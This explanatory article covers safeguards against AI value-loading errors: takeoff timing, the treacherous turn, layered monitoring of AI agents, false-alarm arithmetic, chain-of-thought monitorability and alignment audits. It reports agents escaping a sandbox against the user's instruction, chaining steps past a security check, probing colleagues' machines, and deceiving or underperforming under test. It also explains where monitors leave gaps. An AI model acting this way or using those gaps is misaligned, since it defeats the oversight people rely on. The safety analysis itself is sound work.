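# Secondary safeguards against value-loading errors in AI, and how long each takes to build

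## Value-loading errors, secondary safeguards and the time they need

Value loading is the process of giving an artificial intelligence (AI) system the goals and values its makers intend. A value-loading error is a difference between the intended values and the ones the system actually has. Such an error can go unnoticed, even after the system has done well in its tests and gone into use. Developers try to prevent these errors in training. Secondary safeguards are measures to detect or correct the errors that training does not prevent.

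Secondary safeguards include monitors, alignment audits, tripwires, and oversight by companies, outside evaluators and governments. A monitor is a system, usually another AI model, that reads what a deployed AI does and flags suspicious behaviour. An alignment audit is a structured investigation of whether a model has unintended goals. A tripwire is a condition, fixed in advance, that triggers a stop or a restriction. Nearly all of these safeguards work better if the AI is corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction, retraining or shutdown, and some work only if it is.

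Safeguards take time to build, and then time to act when something goes wrong. Both delays could matter a great deal during a takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. By the end of that period, a system with the wrong values might be too capable for anyone to correct.

### How a system ends up with the wrong values

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a platform video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random positions, the agent still ran and jumped skilfully but tended to ignore the coin and head for the end of the level. The researchers had wanted the agent to collect the coin,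 but it had learned something closer to going right.

The reward was properly specified, but during training "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" earned the same reward, so the training scores could not show which goal the agent had learned. Going right was a proxy, a goal that matched the intended one in training but differed from it elsewhere. The difference appeared only when circumstances changed, after the agent had already learned the wrong goal.

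Errors can also enter earlier, when people put the goal into words or code. Soares, in *The Value Learning Problem*, points out that a machine follows its program, which may poorly express what people had in mind. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) gives imagined examples of "perverse instantiation", in which a superintelligence (an AI far more intelligent than humans) satisfies the letter of its goal but violates the intention behind it. If the goal is to make people smile, it paralyses their faces into permanent grins. If the programmers forbid it to interfere directly with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles. If the goal is to maximize its own reward signal, it seizes the mechanism that issues the reward.

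Modest goals may not help. Bostrom argues that an AI that wants to make at least one million paperclips would never be entirely certain it had made them. Making more would always raise the probability a little, so it would have no reason to stop. These are thought experiments about an agent that maximizes one explicitly written goal, which is not how developers build current language models. The CoinRun agent is real but very small. In both cases, a patch or a good test score can seem to solve the problem long before the problem is solved.

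The computer scientist Ernest Davis thought Bostrom had misjudged where the difficulty lies. *Superintelligence 20*, a 2015 instalment of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, reproduces his objection. Davis argued that a superintelligence able to manipulate people would need a good grasp of what they consider moral, and he found it hard to see why getting it to act accordingly would then be technically difficult. He proposed naming a set of admirable people, all dead so that the AI could not manipulate their preferences, and instructing the AI not to do anything they would mostly have seriously disapproved of. One commenter replied that the AI could rewrite the books about them.

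Bostrom's book already contains a more general reply, which is that the AI may understand what its makers meant but still have whatever goal they actually gave it. It would then study their intentions mainly so that it could pretend to share them until its makers could no longer interfere. Davis looks right about the understanding, since today's language models discuss ordinary morality fluently without anyone having defined moral terms for them in code. But the important question for secondary safeguards is whether that understanding governs what a system does. The same understanding also makes it easier for a system to show its makers what they hope to see.

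Another commenter under *Superintelligence 20* split the job into three steps: deciding what we want, writing it down formally, and making it the AI's actual motive. Failures in the second and third steps are value-loading errors, but a bad choice in the first is not. If the makers choose a harmful goal and the system adopts it, the system has exactly the values they intended, so a safeguard that compares the system with its makers' intentions will not detect a problem.

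### The control problem

Bostrom's control problem is how to control what a superintelligence would do. He divides the proposed answers into capability control, which limits what the AI can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it wants.

*Superintelligence 13*, from the same reading group, summarizes the forms of capability control. Boxing minimizes contact between the AI and the outside world. Incentive methods arrange the AI's surroundings so that it benefits from cooperating. Stunting limits its faculties or its information, and tripwires shut it down if it crosses a boundary. Motivation selection includes writing the rules or goals directly, giving the AI only modest ambitions, giving it a procedure for working out the right values, and starting from a mind with decent motives and making it smarter.

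Value loading is a form of motivation selection. Most secondary safeguards rely on capability control, since they stop or restrict a system while people decide what to do with it. The eventual repair is usually to load values again by retraining, which can fail for the same reasons as the first attempt.

Neither the book nor the reading group treats capability control as a permanent solution. According to *Superintelligence 13*, boxing, stunting and tripwires seem to stall a superintelligence without making its full abilities safe to use, and a less careful developer's unconstrained AI could overtake the controlled one in the meantime. This weakness is serious in a permanent solution but less so in a secondary safeguard, which only has to hold until the error is repaired.

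An AI system may be unable to represent any humanly meaningful value while it is unintelligent, and may be able to resist attempts to change its motives once it is superintelligent. Developers therefore have to load its values between these two stages, and correct any errors before it can resist.

#### The treacherous turn

Bostrom argued that testing a new AI in a closed environment, and releasing it only if it behaves well, would not reliably screen out unfriendly systems, because friendly and unfriendly systems both benefit from behaving well under test. An unfriendly AI that is intelligent enough would realise that cooperating leads to release, which serves its goals. It might deliberately fail some of the harder tests to hide how capable it had become, and it might adjust its thinking if it suspected that its programmers were reading its internal workings. Such an AI cooperates while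 it is weak, and more so as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough that human opposition no longer matters, it acts on its real values without warning, which Bostrom called the treacherous turn.

A misleading track record makes the turn harder to anticipate. Bostrom imagined decades in which driverless vehicles and military robots have fewer accidents as their software improves. People would reasonably conclude that smarter AI is safer, and this would be true until a system became smart enough for the relation to reverse.

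The turn can happen without a plan made in advance. Suppose an AI's goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. For a long time the only way it can do this is to be helpful, pleasant and profitable. Then it becomes capable enough to work out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more reliably. In this version the earlier good behaviour was sincere, so far as the word applies, and an audit a month before would have found no hidden plan. The CoinRun agent is a similar but harmless case. It hid nothing, but its good performance in training was still no evidence that it had learned to seek the coin.

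Some reviewers, including two quoted in *Superintelligence 13*, thought the worry was overblown because people could always step in afterwards. The science writer Brian Clegg felt that Bostrom had not thought enough about basic ways of switching an AI off, if necessary by shutting down the power station. The technology writer Kevin Kelly called the matter an engineering problem, since an AI's creators would change its algorithms if they regretted its decisions. He thought it highly improbable that engineers would program an AI that nobody could alter.

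Kelly's picture is a fair description of how people correct ordinary software, and of what secondary safeguards should achieve, but it can fail even if engineers do nothing strange. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a journal review of the book, sets out Bostrom's claim that certain sub-goals would be useful to many kinds of agents whatever their final goals. One of these is keeping their present goals intact, so an AI might come to resist alteration without anyone having designed it to. The plan to change the algorithms also depends on somebody noticing the bad decision, the people in charge agreeing on what to do, and the system still being within their reach. Each of those takes time, and neither Kelly nor Clegg says how much would be available.

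#### The singleton

Rivals also provide correction from outside, but a singleton has no rival that can effectively oppose it. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that can prevent threats to its own supremacy and exert effective control over the main features of its domain. A democratic world republic could qualify, and so could a dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine. Singletons can be good, and Bostrom says they could solve problems, such as arms races, that separate states may be unable to solve.

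A singleton's weakness is in handling mistakes. When an ordinary state adopts a ruinous economic system, other states may overtake it or intervene, some of its people may leave, and more successful societies give reformers a model to copy. Bostrom notes that none of these protections would operate in a bad singleton, which might also be stable forever. If an AI with a value-loading error became a singleton (whether any AI would is disputed), nobody outside it could correct the error. Any correction would have to come from mechanisms that people had built in beforehand and that the AI still respected.

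### Fast, moderate and slow takeoffs

Bostrom starts the clock on a takeoff when a machine reaches rough parity with a representative human adult who has access to modern information sources and tools. He stops it at "strong superintelligence", a level vastly beyond the combined intellect of present-day humanity. He then distinguishes three speeds by what people could do in the time:

- A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days. People could at most take some simple action, comparable to opening the briefcase that holds nuclear launch codes, or one that they had planned and programmed in advance. Everything depends on what is already in place.
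- A moderate takeoff lasts months or years. People have some chance to respond, but in Bostrom's judgement not enough time to develop or deploy new systems. They can apply the systems they have.
- A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries. People can try one approach after another, train new experts and negotiate treaties, and better solutions would make most of the earlier preparations obsolete.

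He thought the slow version was improbable, but conceded that the faster ones have no precedent outside myth and religion. Brundage reports that several researchers doubt whether a single project could pull so far ahead so quickly.

The categories are coarse for judging safeguards. They omit takeoffs lasting a few weeks, and "months or years" groups a three-month takeoff with a four-year one. The claim that a moderate takeoff leaves no time for new systems is much more convincing for three months than for four years. A monitoring system that takes nine months to build could not be finished during the shorter takeoff but is quite feasible in the longer one. Knowing that a takeoff is moderate is therefore not enough to tell whether there is time for a new safeguard, which also depends on how long that safeguard takes to build.

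### What a secondary safeguard has to beat

Whether a safeguard counts as secondary depends on when it acts. Retraining is ordinary value loading when developers use it to shape a new model, but it is a secondary safeguard when they use it to remove a fault found after release. Tests of a model's values can fall into either category, because the same test can guide training or catch errors that training missed.

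A secondary safeguard acts after the error, so it helps only if the error can still be corrected by then. Many errors can be corrected, even after they do real damage. If a deployed model gives slanted financial advice for a month, its developer can still withdraw it, compensate people and fix the model. Irreversible harm is harm that no later correction can undo, and it includes losing the ability to correct the system at all. Bostrom makes a related distinction between benign failures, such as a project running out of money, and "malignant" ones, which involve an existential catastrophe and remove the opportunity to try again. He observes that at most one malignant failure can happen. Engineers in other fields make things safer largely by studying accidents, but nobody would be able to study a malignant failure afterwards.

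Three lengths of calendar time decide whether a safeguard is of use:

- Build lead time runs from serious work on the safeguard to its working, tested, across the systems it must cover.
- Response time is how long the finished safeguard needs to detect an error, reach a decision and correct the error.
- The correction window runs from the start of takeoff until people can no longer correct the AI systems in use.

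The definition of build lead time is deliberately strict. If five companies run comparable models, a prototype that works on one company's model does not count as a finished build.

The correction window can be shorter or longer than the takeoff. It would close early if an AI became able to resist its operators long before it reached strong superintelligence, or if copies of it spread to computers that nobody could trace. It could stay open after the takeoff if the resulting systems were corrigible.

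### The two timing conditions

The first condition concerns building. The build time still remaining when takeoff starts must fit in the correction window. If B is the build lead time, P the part of it that people have completed before takeoff, and W the correction window, then

B − P ≤ W.

If a safeguard takes five years to build and work on it began three years before takeoff, two years of work remain at takeoff. It can be finished within a three-year correction window but not a one-year window. There must also be time for at least one correction after the safeguard is finished, so the window must cover the remaining build time plus one response time.

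If work proceeds at a steady pace, starting a year earlier is worth as much as having a window a year longer, and people have far more control over when they start. A safeguard finished before takeoff begins satisfies the condition for any window that leaves time to respond, and in a fast takeoff only such safeguards satisfy it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report whose text was drafted by language models under human direction, describes the same problem for institutional preparation in general. According to the report, if the forecasters who expect human-level AI within one to four years are correct, much of the preparation it describes would need to be radically compressed or might come too late, which it treats as a reason to hurry.

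The second condition is that, when a safeguard is used, detection, decision and repair together must take less time than the error takes to cause irreversible harm. Both times are measured from when the error begins to affect what the system does.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a monitor detects the error in 30 minutes, the people responsible take 3 days to decide what to do, and retraining, testing and redeploying the model takes 3 weeks. The total response time is about 24 days. If the error would take a year to do irreversible harm, the safeguard succeeds with about eleven months to spare, but if it would take only a week, the fix comes 17 days too late.

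Better detection cannot fix this failure. Detection takes only half an hour of the 24 days, and even an instant decision would leave three weeks of repair. With a 3-day decision, the repair would have to take less than 4 days to beat the one-week error. Alternatively, someone would have to shut down or restrict the system at once to stop the harm during the repair.

Now suppose that AI systems work ten times faster and the people around them do not. The monitor is an AI, so it speeds up too, but decision and repair depend on people and take as long as before.

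| | AI at original speed | AI ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 30 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Decision | 3 days | 3 days |
| Repair | 3 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Response time | about 24 days | about 24 days |
| Error that needed a year to do irreversible harm | 365 days: in time | 36.5 days: in time |
| Error that needed 100 days | 100 days: in time | 10 days: too late |
| Error that needed a week | 7 days: too late | 17 hours: too late |

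The year-long error can still be corrected, but the margin has fallen from eleven months to less than two weeks. The error that needed 100 days was comfortably correctable before and can no longer be corrected, even though the safeguard works as well as it did. The same is true of every error that originally needed between 24 and 240 days.

The general rule is short. Let h be the days of response that depend on people, a the days of response that AI does at original speed, H the days the error originally needs, and k the speed-up. The response takes h + a/k days and the harm takes H/k days, so the safeguard is in time only while

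k < (H − a) / h.

With the numbers above and a year-long error, h is 24 and a is close to zero, so the safeguard fails once AI works about 15 times faster. If AI could do two of the three weeks of repair, h would fall to 10 and a would rise to 14, and the safeguard would hold until AI worked about 35 times faster. Handing work to AI therefore helps, but the days that still depend on people set the limit. It also means relying on AI to repair AI, which is risky if the AI doing the repair has the same flaw.

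The table assumes that harm speeds up in proportion to the AI. This is plausible for harm done through software, such as the AI breaking into computers or copying itself elsewhere, but pessimistic for harm that requires building factories or moving materials. Such physical harm would speed up less, so people would have more time.

The assumption that the human steps stay slow is easier to defend. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that rapid AI progress would force the world to handle major challenges much faster than human institutions were made to, without time for extended deliberation or slow trial and error. Reviews on a fixed schedule are one example. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments of AI progress would be too slow to inform decisions if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s. An annual audit of a model's values would have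 the same problem. Even if the audit never misses anything, an error that appears at a random moment waits six months on average for the next one, more than seven times the whole response time in the illustration.

The 30 minutes for detection is the most optimistic figure in the example, because the error may not be visible. In a treacherous turn, the AI behaves well for as long as people could still correct it, so a safeguard that monitors only behaviour has nothing to detect. Once the behaviour changes, there may be almost no time left before irreversible harm, and no plausible speed of decision or repair would then satisfy the second condition. A safeguard could satisfy it only by finding the wrong values before the AI acted on them, or by limiting in advance what the AI could do.

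## Monitoring deployed AI systems

OpenAI now aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting suspicious activity by one of its most capable models. That is fast enough for many errors, but the target covers only errors that show in what a model does or writes, and only where a monitor is running.

Most of this monitoring concerns AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. An agent might run commands, edit files or send messages for hours with nobody watching. A person could not keep up with the records of more than a few agents, so companies use AI models to read them.

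### What a monitor reads

The plainest evidence of an agent's behaviour is its tool calls, the requests it sends to make other software do something. Most current agents also write out their reasoning before they act, in text called the chain of thought. Monitors can also use the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while producing each word. A small classifier can learn to detect patterns in those numbers that tend to accompany bad behaviour.

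OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes a system that uses all of these. Misalignment is the usual word in the field for a model's departure from what its developer intends. Going by the accounts in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* and Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a suspicious session passes through up to four layers:

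1. Activation probes, which are cheap classifiers, scan the model's internal activity. OpenAI set them to catch as much as possible and accepts many false alarms in return.
2. A second AI model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. It checks for deception, unauthorized actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation.
3. An investigating agent takes the cases that the second model flags. It can read the agent's whole history, reconstruct what happened and run code in isolation to test the evidence.
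4. For sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other records, then decides whether to alert a person.

The more resource-intensive layers check only a small part of the traffic. OpenAI is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, so it also sends the second layer a random 5% of the activity that the probes do not flag. Random sampling can catch repeated misbehaviour but will usually miss a single incident. If the probes miss one bad session, the sample has a 5% chance of including it. If they miss 14 such sessions, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%, and it reaches 95% only after 59 missed sessions. The second layer must also detect the problem in the sampled session.

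OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that a likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers a page to the company's safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A person has to do this, although eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) made it sound automatic by reporting that the process is "immediately halted" at that point.

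*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a service that OpenAI announced in November for stopping models on its research computers. Every job that runs a model gets an identity number, and the software that produces the model's output checks with Control Room that the job may continue. Once a person or a monitor orders a stop, Control Room refuses all further requests from that job within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, it refuses requests from every job. A stop prevents the model from producing more output, but it cannot take back a message the agent has already sent.

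Together, the targets allow about an hour from detection to a stop: 30 minutes to raise the alert, 30 to rule out a false alarm and 35 seconds to act. Responses have sometimes been faster. When a model reached the internet from a supposedly sealed training environment in September 2026, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began looking into it three minutes later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. The hour covers only containing an error, and correcting the model takes much longer.

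### Reading the record afterwards

The simplest monitor reads a session after it has finished. OpenAI's first large monitor of its internal coding agents, a model called GPT-5.4 Thinking, worked this way. IT Brief UK reported that when OpenAI described the monitor in March 2026, it had been running for five months and had read tens of millions of sessions. No real session had triggered a highest-severity alert, which is meant for behavior such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 sessions had triggered moderate alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. The monitor had access to everything the agent had seen and done, including its reasoning, and OpenAI said the more serious cases reached a human reviewer within 30 minutes.

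Zero alerts at the top level is encouraging, but how encouraging depends on what share of scheming sessions the monitor would catch, which nobody knew. Suppose it would catch 95% of them, each independently of the others. The chance of it missing two such sessions would then be 1 in 400, so zero alerts would be strong evidence that there had been at most one. If the monitor could not detect some kind of scheming, zero alerts would be no evidence against that kind. OpenAI's main reported check was that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported on their own, and some that they had not. That is a weak test, because employees report what they happen to notice.

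Reviewing a session after it ends cannot prevent what the model did in it, but can stop the next one. The delay varies widely. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) compares three developers and reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reviews transcripts of internal use after the fact, using monitors weaker than the models they watch. For some of the traffic, it reviews only a 0.2% sample. In one case, Anthropic took 72 days, from 18 July to 28 September, to discover that a model had sent a false tip to the police.

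### Monitoring that can interrupt

A monitor that runs during a session can pause it, but has to judge the session before it is complete. The usual controls avoid this difficulty by judging each action separately, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains how that approach failed with a model built to work alone for very long periods.

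OpenAI had given a limited group of staff access to the model, which had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Earlier models tended to stop and return to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one test, the user had told it to post its results only to an internal messaging channel, but the task's instructions said to post them publicly, and the model followed those. It spent about an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the isolated environment it was supposed to stay in, and published the results on a public website. In another case, it got past a security check through a series of steps, each of which could look acceptable alone. A control that checks only whether the next action is allowed will miss this, so it also has to evaluate what the whole sequence is leading to.

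The published results were harmless, but they show why the second timing condition is hard to meet. OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but other participants in the contest had already seen the technique, and six later record entries cite it.

OpenAI paused access to the model and rebuilt the safeguards. It turned the observed failures into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions over longer sessions. It also built a monitor that reads the whole sequence as it develops and can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if they judge the alarm to be false. This is sensible for an over-eager coding agent, but the user wants the task finished and so has a reason to dismiss the alarm.

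To test the new monitor, OpenAI reran the model in a small set of internal settings where it had misbehaved before, this time with the safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed session, the model explored other machines without good reason and tried, unsuccessfully, to get into some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on its machine. The command timed out, so rating this miss as low-severity seems to credit the safeguards for what was partly luck.

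The replay is also a fairly easy test. OpenAI notes that a rerun does not always reproduce the original misconduct, because of randomness and imperfectly reconstructed settings. More importantly, the company built the safeguards in response to these same failures, so the test shows that they would catch a repetition but provides much less evidence about new kinds of failure. OpenAI then restored limited access and had seen no serious circumvention by the time of its 20 July report, several weeks later.

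### Coverage, cost and build lead time

A monitor can fail by not running. In its plan for controlling its own agents, Google DeepMind proposes to measure monitoring by coverage, ability to detect and response time. In 2026, companies fell short most visibly on coverage.

In March OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic was outside its monitoring. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, tested the system between 21 July and 11 August. According to Diario TI, they found that about 10% of the coding traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unread between May and July, and that the monitoring could fail to run at all in some circumstances. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the faults. Diario TI also reports that the agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July began in cybersecurity evaluations where these monitors were not switched on.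 OpenAI later replayed that incident, and the results suggested that its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than 30 hours before the break-in. The replay was not independently validated.

Coverage then grew quickly. By 18 August, OpenAI required monitoring of its models above a certain capability during all reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) and all evaluations that involved tools. By 29 October, it was monitoring every training run of this kind, every evaluation and every tool-using environment for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026. It was monitoring most, but not all, of the work done by somewhat weaker models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, claims that monitoring covers most internal and external deployment settings, including all internal deployments that use tools.

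The August system is the best guide to how long a first version takes, since OpenAI had it running about a month after the July incident, although it built on an older monitor. The monitor for the long-horizon model may have taken a similar time. OpenAI announced that model's mathematical result around 20 May and had restored access some weeks before 20 July. The entire repair therefore took less than two months if the pause came after the announcement, but OpenAI does not date the pause, and it could have begun earlier. One to three months seems a fair estimate for a company that already has capable models, good records and a safety team.

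Broad coverage took much longer. OpenAI's coding monitor must have started running around October 2025, and work on it presumably began earlier. Thirteen months after it started, OpenAI claimed to monitor "most" settings. A finished build has to cover every system that needs it, so OpenAI's lead time is already over a year and still growing. Other developers are further behind or have published less. Google DeepMind has reported a prototype that reviewed about a million coding tasks after they were completed, and a live monitor for one agent, Gemini Spark. At a guess, the leading companies together might take two years.

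The serial floor, the part of a lead time that extra labour cannot shorten, probably made up less than half of that year. The spread of coverage between July and October looks more like a change of priority than the end of a long technical wait. But several of the gaps were discovered only because something went wrong or because outsiders spent weeks testing, and more engineers could have closed those gaps sooner only once somebody had found them.

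Computing power is another constraint. In August OpenAI estimated that monitoring requires roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, meaning the compute used to run models rather than train them. That is one-sixth of the combined total, with large variation between kinds of work. The estimate does not cover everything a computing cluster does, although eWeek described it as giving up a fifth of one. A rich company that has planned for monitoring can supply this much compute. A company that decided in the middle of a takeoff to monitor everything would have to find the hardware or take it from the work it was racing to finish.

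### The arithmetic of false alarms

Truly bad sessions are rare, and this makes even an excellent monitor wrong most of the time that it raises an alarm. Take 10 million sessions, of which 100 are truly bad. The monitor catches 95% of the bad ones and raises a false alarm on only 0.01% of the others. It then produces

- 0.95 × 100 = 95 true alerts, and
- 0.0001 × 9,999,900 ≈ 1,000 false ones.

Reviewers receive 1,095 alerts, and about one in twelve is genuine. In general, if p is the share of sessions that are bad, s the share of bad sessions the monitor catches and f its false-alarm rate, the genuine share of alerts is

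ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

Because p is tiny, the result depends far more on the false-alarm rate, f, than on s. Raising s from 95% to 100% would add five true alerts. The next table keeps s at 95% and varies f, assuming that a person needs 20 minutes for each alert.

| False-alarm rate | Alerts | Genuine share | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,095 | 0.9% | 3,365 hours |
| 0.01% | 1,095 | 8.7% | 365 hours |
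| 0.001% | 195 | 49% | 65 hours |

This is why companies use monitors in layers. Suppose a second, more careful monitor rereads the 1,095 alerts, dismisses 90% of the false ones and keeps 95% of the true ones. Reviewers then see about 190 alerts, nearly half of them genuine, but the two monitors together miss ten bad sessions, up from five with the first alone. The calculation assumes that the second monitor makes its mistakes independently of the first, which is doubtful if they are similar models reading the same text.

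Gaps in coverage reduce detection further. If a tenth of the traffic goes unread and the 100 bad sessions are spread evenly through the traffic, the first monitor catches about 86 of them. It catches fewer if an agent's misconduct makes a session more likely to go unread.

False alarms slow responses as well as adding work, because staff who get too many alerts stop treating them as urgent or turn them off. Diario TI reports that outside the most advanced training runs, OpenAI's alerts to human staff work only during office hours, and that the company has switched them off for internal coding traffic. The monitors still scan the traffic, but if an alert is raised at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody reads it until 9 a.m. on Monday, it has waited 63 hours, and detecting the problem within 15 minutes makes little difference.

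A takeoff would increase the review workload. If AI systems did ten times as much work in the same period, with the same share of bad sessions, the 365 hours of review would become 3,650. The automated layers could grow with the traffic at the same 20% overhead, but human review would require more reviewers or leave more of the judgement to the automated layers.

### How far written reasoning can be relied on

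Much of a monitor's effectiveness comes from reading the agent's chain of thought. An action such as opening a file is often ambiguous, and the reasoning written just before it may explain why the agent did it. In the long-horizon episode, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was getting round a security check.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 position paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, gives the general case for monitoring a model's written reasoning. Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell from the outside what a model is doing and why. On hard tasks, current models have to use the written text as working memory, so plans that need working out tend to leave traces there. Models also often write down their intentions when they do not need to. The paper calls this opportunity fragile because different training, or new designs that let a model reason without words,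 could remove it.

Early in 2026 the evidence was reassuring. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports on over 14,000 tasks in which researchers told models to obey a rule in their reasoning, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". GPT-5.4 Thinking obeyed in 0.3% of cases when its reasoning ran to 10,000 characters. Most of the other models tested stayed below 10%, although one reached 36.1%. The models obeyed such rules far more often in their final answers. If a model cannot keep one word out of its reasoning, it will probably struggle to hide a plan from someone reading that reasoning.

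This inference is limited because the researchers measured whether models could comply with explicit instructions, not whether their reasoning reveals everything that matters. A model could fail to avoid a word and still leave out the real reason for a decision. The result also describes particular models and soon became dated. By October, according to Diario TI, OpenAI was saying that models such as GPT-6 Astra had gained more control over what their reasoning reveals, which makes them harder to monitor. Roughly half a year separates GPT-6 Astra from the earlier model.

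A model's reasoning can mislead a monitor even when it hides nothing. METR examined an incident involving Anthropic's model Mythos 5 in which, according to Diario TI, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it could not. The reasoning probably made the actions sound justified. This was one incident, and in others the reasoning has revealed the model's misbehavior. Still, the result suggests running some monitors that see only actions alongside others that see everything.

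Developers can also make a monitor's evidence unreliable by using it in training. If they penalize a model whenever its reasoning looks bad, it may stop misbehaving or it may only stop writing about it, and the monitor's reports will look the same either way. Anthropic says it does not train its models against the monitor that checks its training data for cheating. A developer that holds back in this way gives up the information it would most like to train on.

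Under the first timing condition, the completed part of a build counts as permanent, but a monitor that depends on written reasoning can lose much of its value when a new model arrives. Some of the work done before takeoff might then have to be repeated during takeoff, when models change faster.

### Wrong values that produce no wrong conduct

Monitoring has mostly found over-eagerness so far. OpenAI's agents worked around restrictions to finish their assigned tasks, and Google DeepMind says that most of its flagged events reflected misunderstanding or excessive zeal, with no hostile intent. These faults are worth fixing, but they are also the easiest for a monitor to find, because the agent visibly does something forbidden. The fact that they make up most of the findings is therefore weak evidence about other kinds of faults.

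Some wrong values would affect conduct only rarely. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may require prolonged observation. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure that happens once in N sessions, a monitor must read about 3N sessions, assuming it recognises every failure it reads. A failure that occurs once in 10 million sessions therefore requires reading about 30 million, which would take months at the volume OpenAI reported in March. The estimate also assumes that the failure could happen in any session. If it depends on circumstances that have not arisen yet, like the moved coin in CoinRun or an AI strong enough to ignore its operators, monitoring will not reveal it beforehand.

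Other wrong values might affect conduct constantly but too slightly to notice. For example, a model that advises millions of people might lean a little towards whatever benefits its developer. Each answer would be defensible, so a monitor that checks one conversation at a time would have nothing to flag. The lean would appear only in a statistical comparison across thousands of conversations, and only if somebody thought to look for it. Monitoring whole sessions instead of single actions solved a similar problem for the long-horizon model, but here the pattern is spread across many sessions.

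The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, praised OpenAI for pausing its model and reporting the failures candidly, but rejected monitoring as a medium- or long-term answer to models that are known to evade restrictions and are getting better at it. He argued that using each incident to find the underlying fault can work, whereas patching symptoms leaves the fault in place while the model grows more capable. METR's October review of Anthropic supports this concern. It concluded that the risk from misaligned models was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, with the safeguards contributing less. On that assessment, monitoring has not yet had to do much to keep the risk low, and a takeoff would remove the limits on ability that have mainly done so.

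## Auditing a model's values, by people and by other AI systems

An alignment audit is an attempt to find wrong goals in a model, including those a monitor cannot flag because they have not yet produced wrong conduct. Auditors can test the model in situations they choose, rather than wait for a revealing one to arise, and can examine its training data and internal workings. An audit is therefore one of the few safeguards that might detect a treacherous turn in advance. Auditors have found many deliberately planted goals and some faults that arose naturally, but nobody knows how many natural faults they miss.

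### Where auditors look

In a behavioural probe, the auditor gives the model a question or a task and studies its response. A few levels with the coin in a different place were enough to expose the CoinRun agent's wrong goal, although thinking of that test was the hard part. A language model is used in far more varied circumstances, so auditors also use methods that do not require guessing which circumstances would expose a problem. They can write the first words of the model's answer and let it continue, which is called prefilling. They can also have the model write the user's next message, which may reveal information the model has learned to withhold from its own replies.

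Auditors with access to the training data can search it for anything that might have taught the model something odd. Semantic search finds passages by meaning, so it can find a document about flattery that never uses the word. Searching works best when the goal is written down in the data. The goal of going right wasn't written anywhere in CoinRun's training levels, so an auditor would have had to notice that the coin never moved.

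Interpretability means reading a model's internal representations, the patterns of activity that stand for the things it is processing. A sparse autoencoder splits this activity into thousands of features, each of which ideally matches a recognisable concept. An activation oracle is a second model that describes the activity in ordinary language. Researchers can also steer a model by adding a pattern to its activity, such as one associated with honesty, and then see how its answers change. These are white-box methods, while black-box methods use only the model's inputs and outputs. White-box methods are attractive because a model that can control its words may be much less able to control its internal activity.

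### The 2025 auditing game

An audit that finds no fault could mean that the model is sound or that the auditors missed something. To tell which, researchers need a model whose fault they already know. In an auditing game, one team plants a fault and other teams try to find it without being told what it is.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known auditing game, which Anthropic organised. The hidden goal concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The researchers trained a model on invented documents about errors that reward models make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors. The model also exploited others that it had only read about, which suggests that it had learned a general goal of getting high scores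 from reward models, including by exploiting their errors. Finally, the researchers trained it to conceal that goal.

Four teams had up to three days to investigate. Three could examine the model's internals and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only talk to the model through its ordinary interface, and failed.

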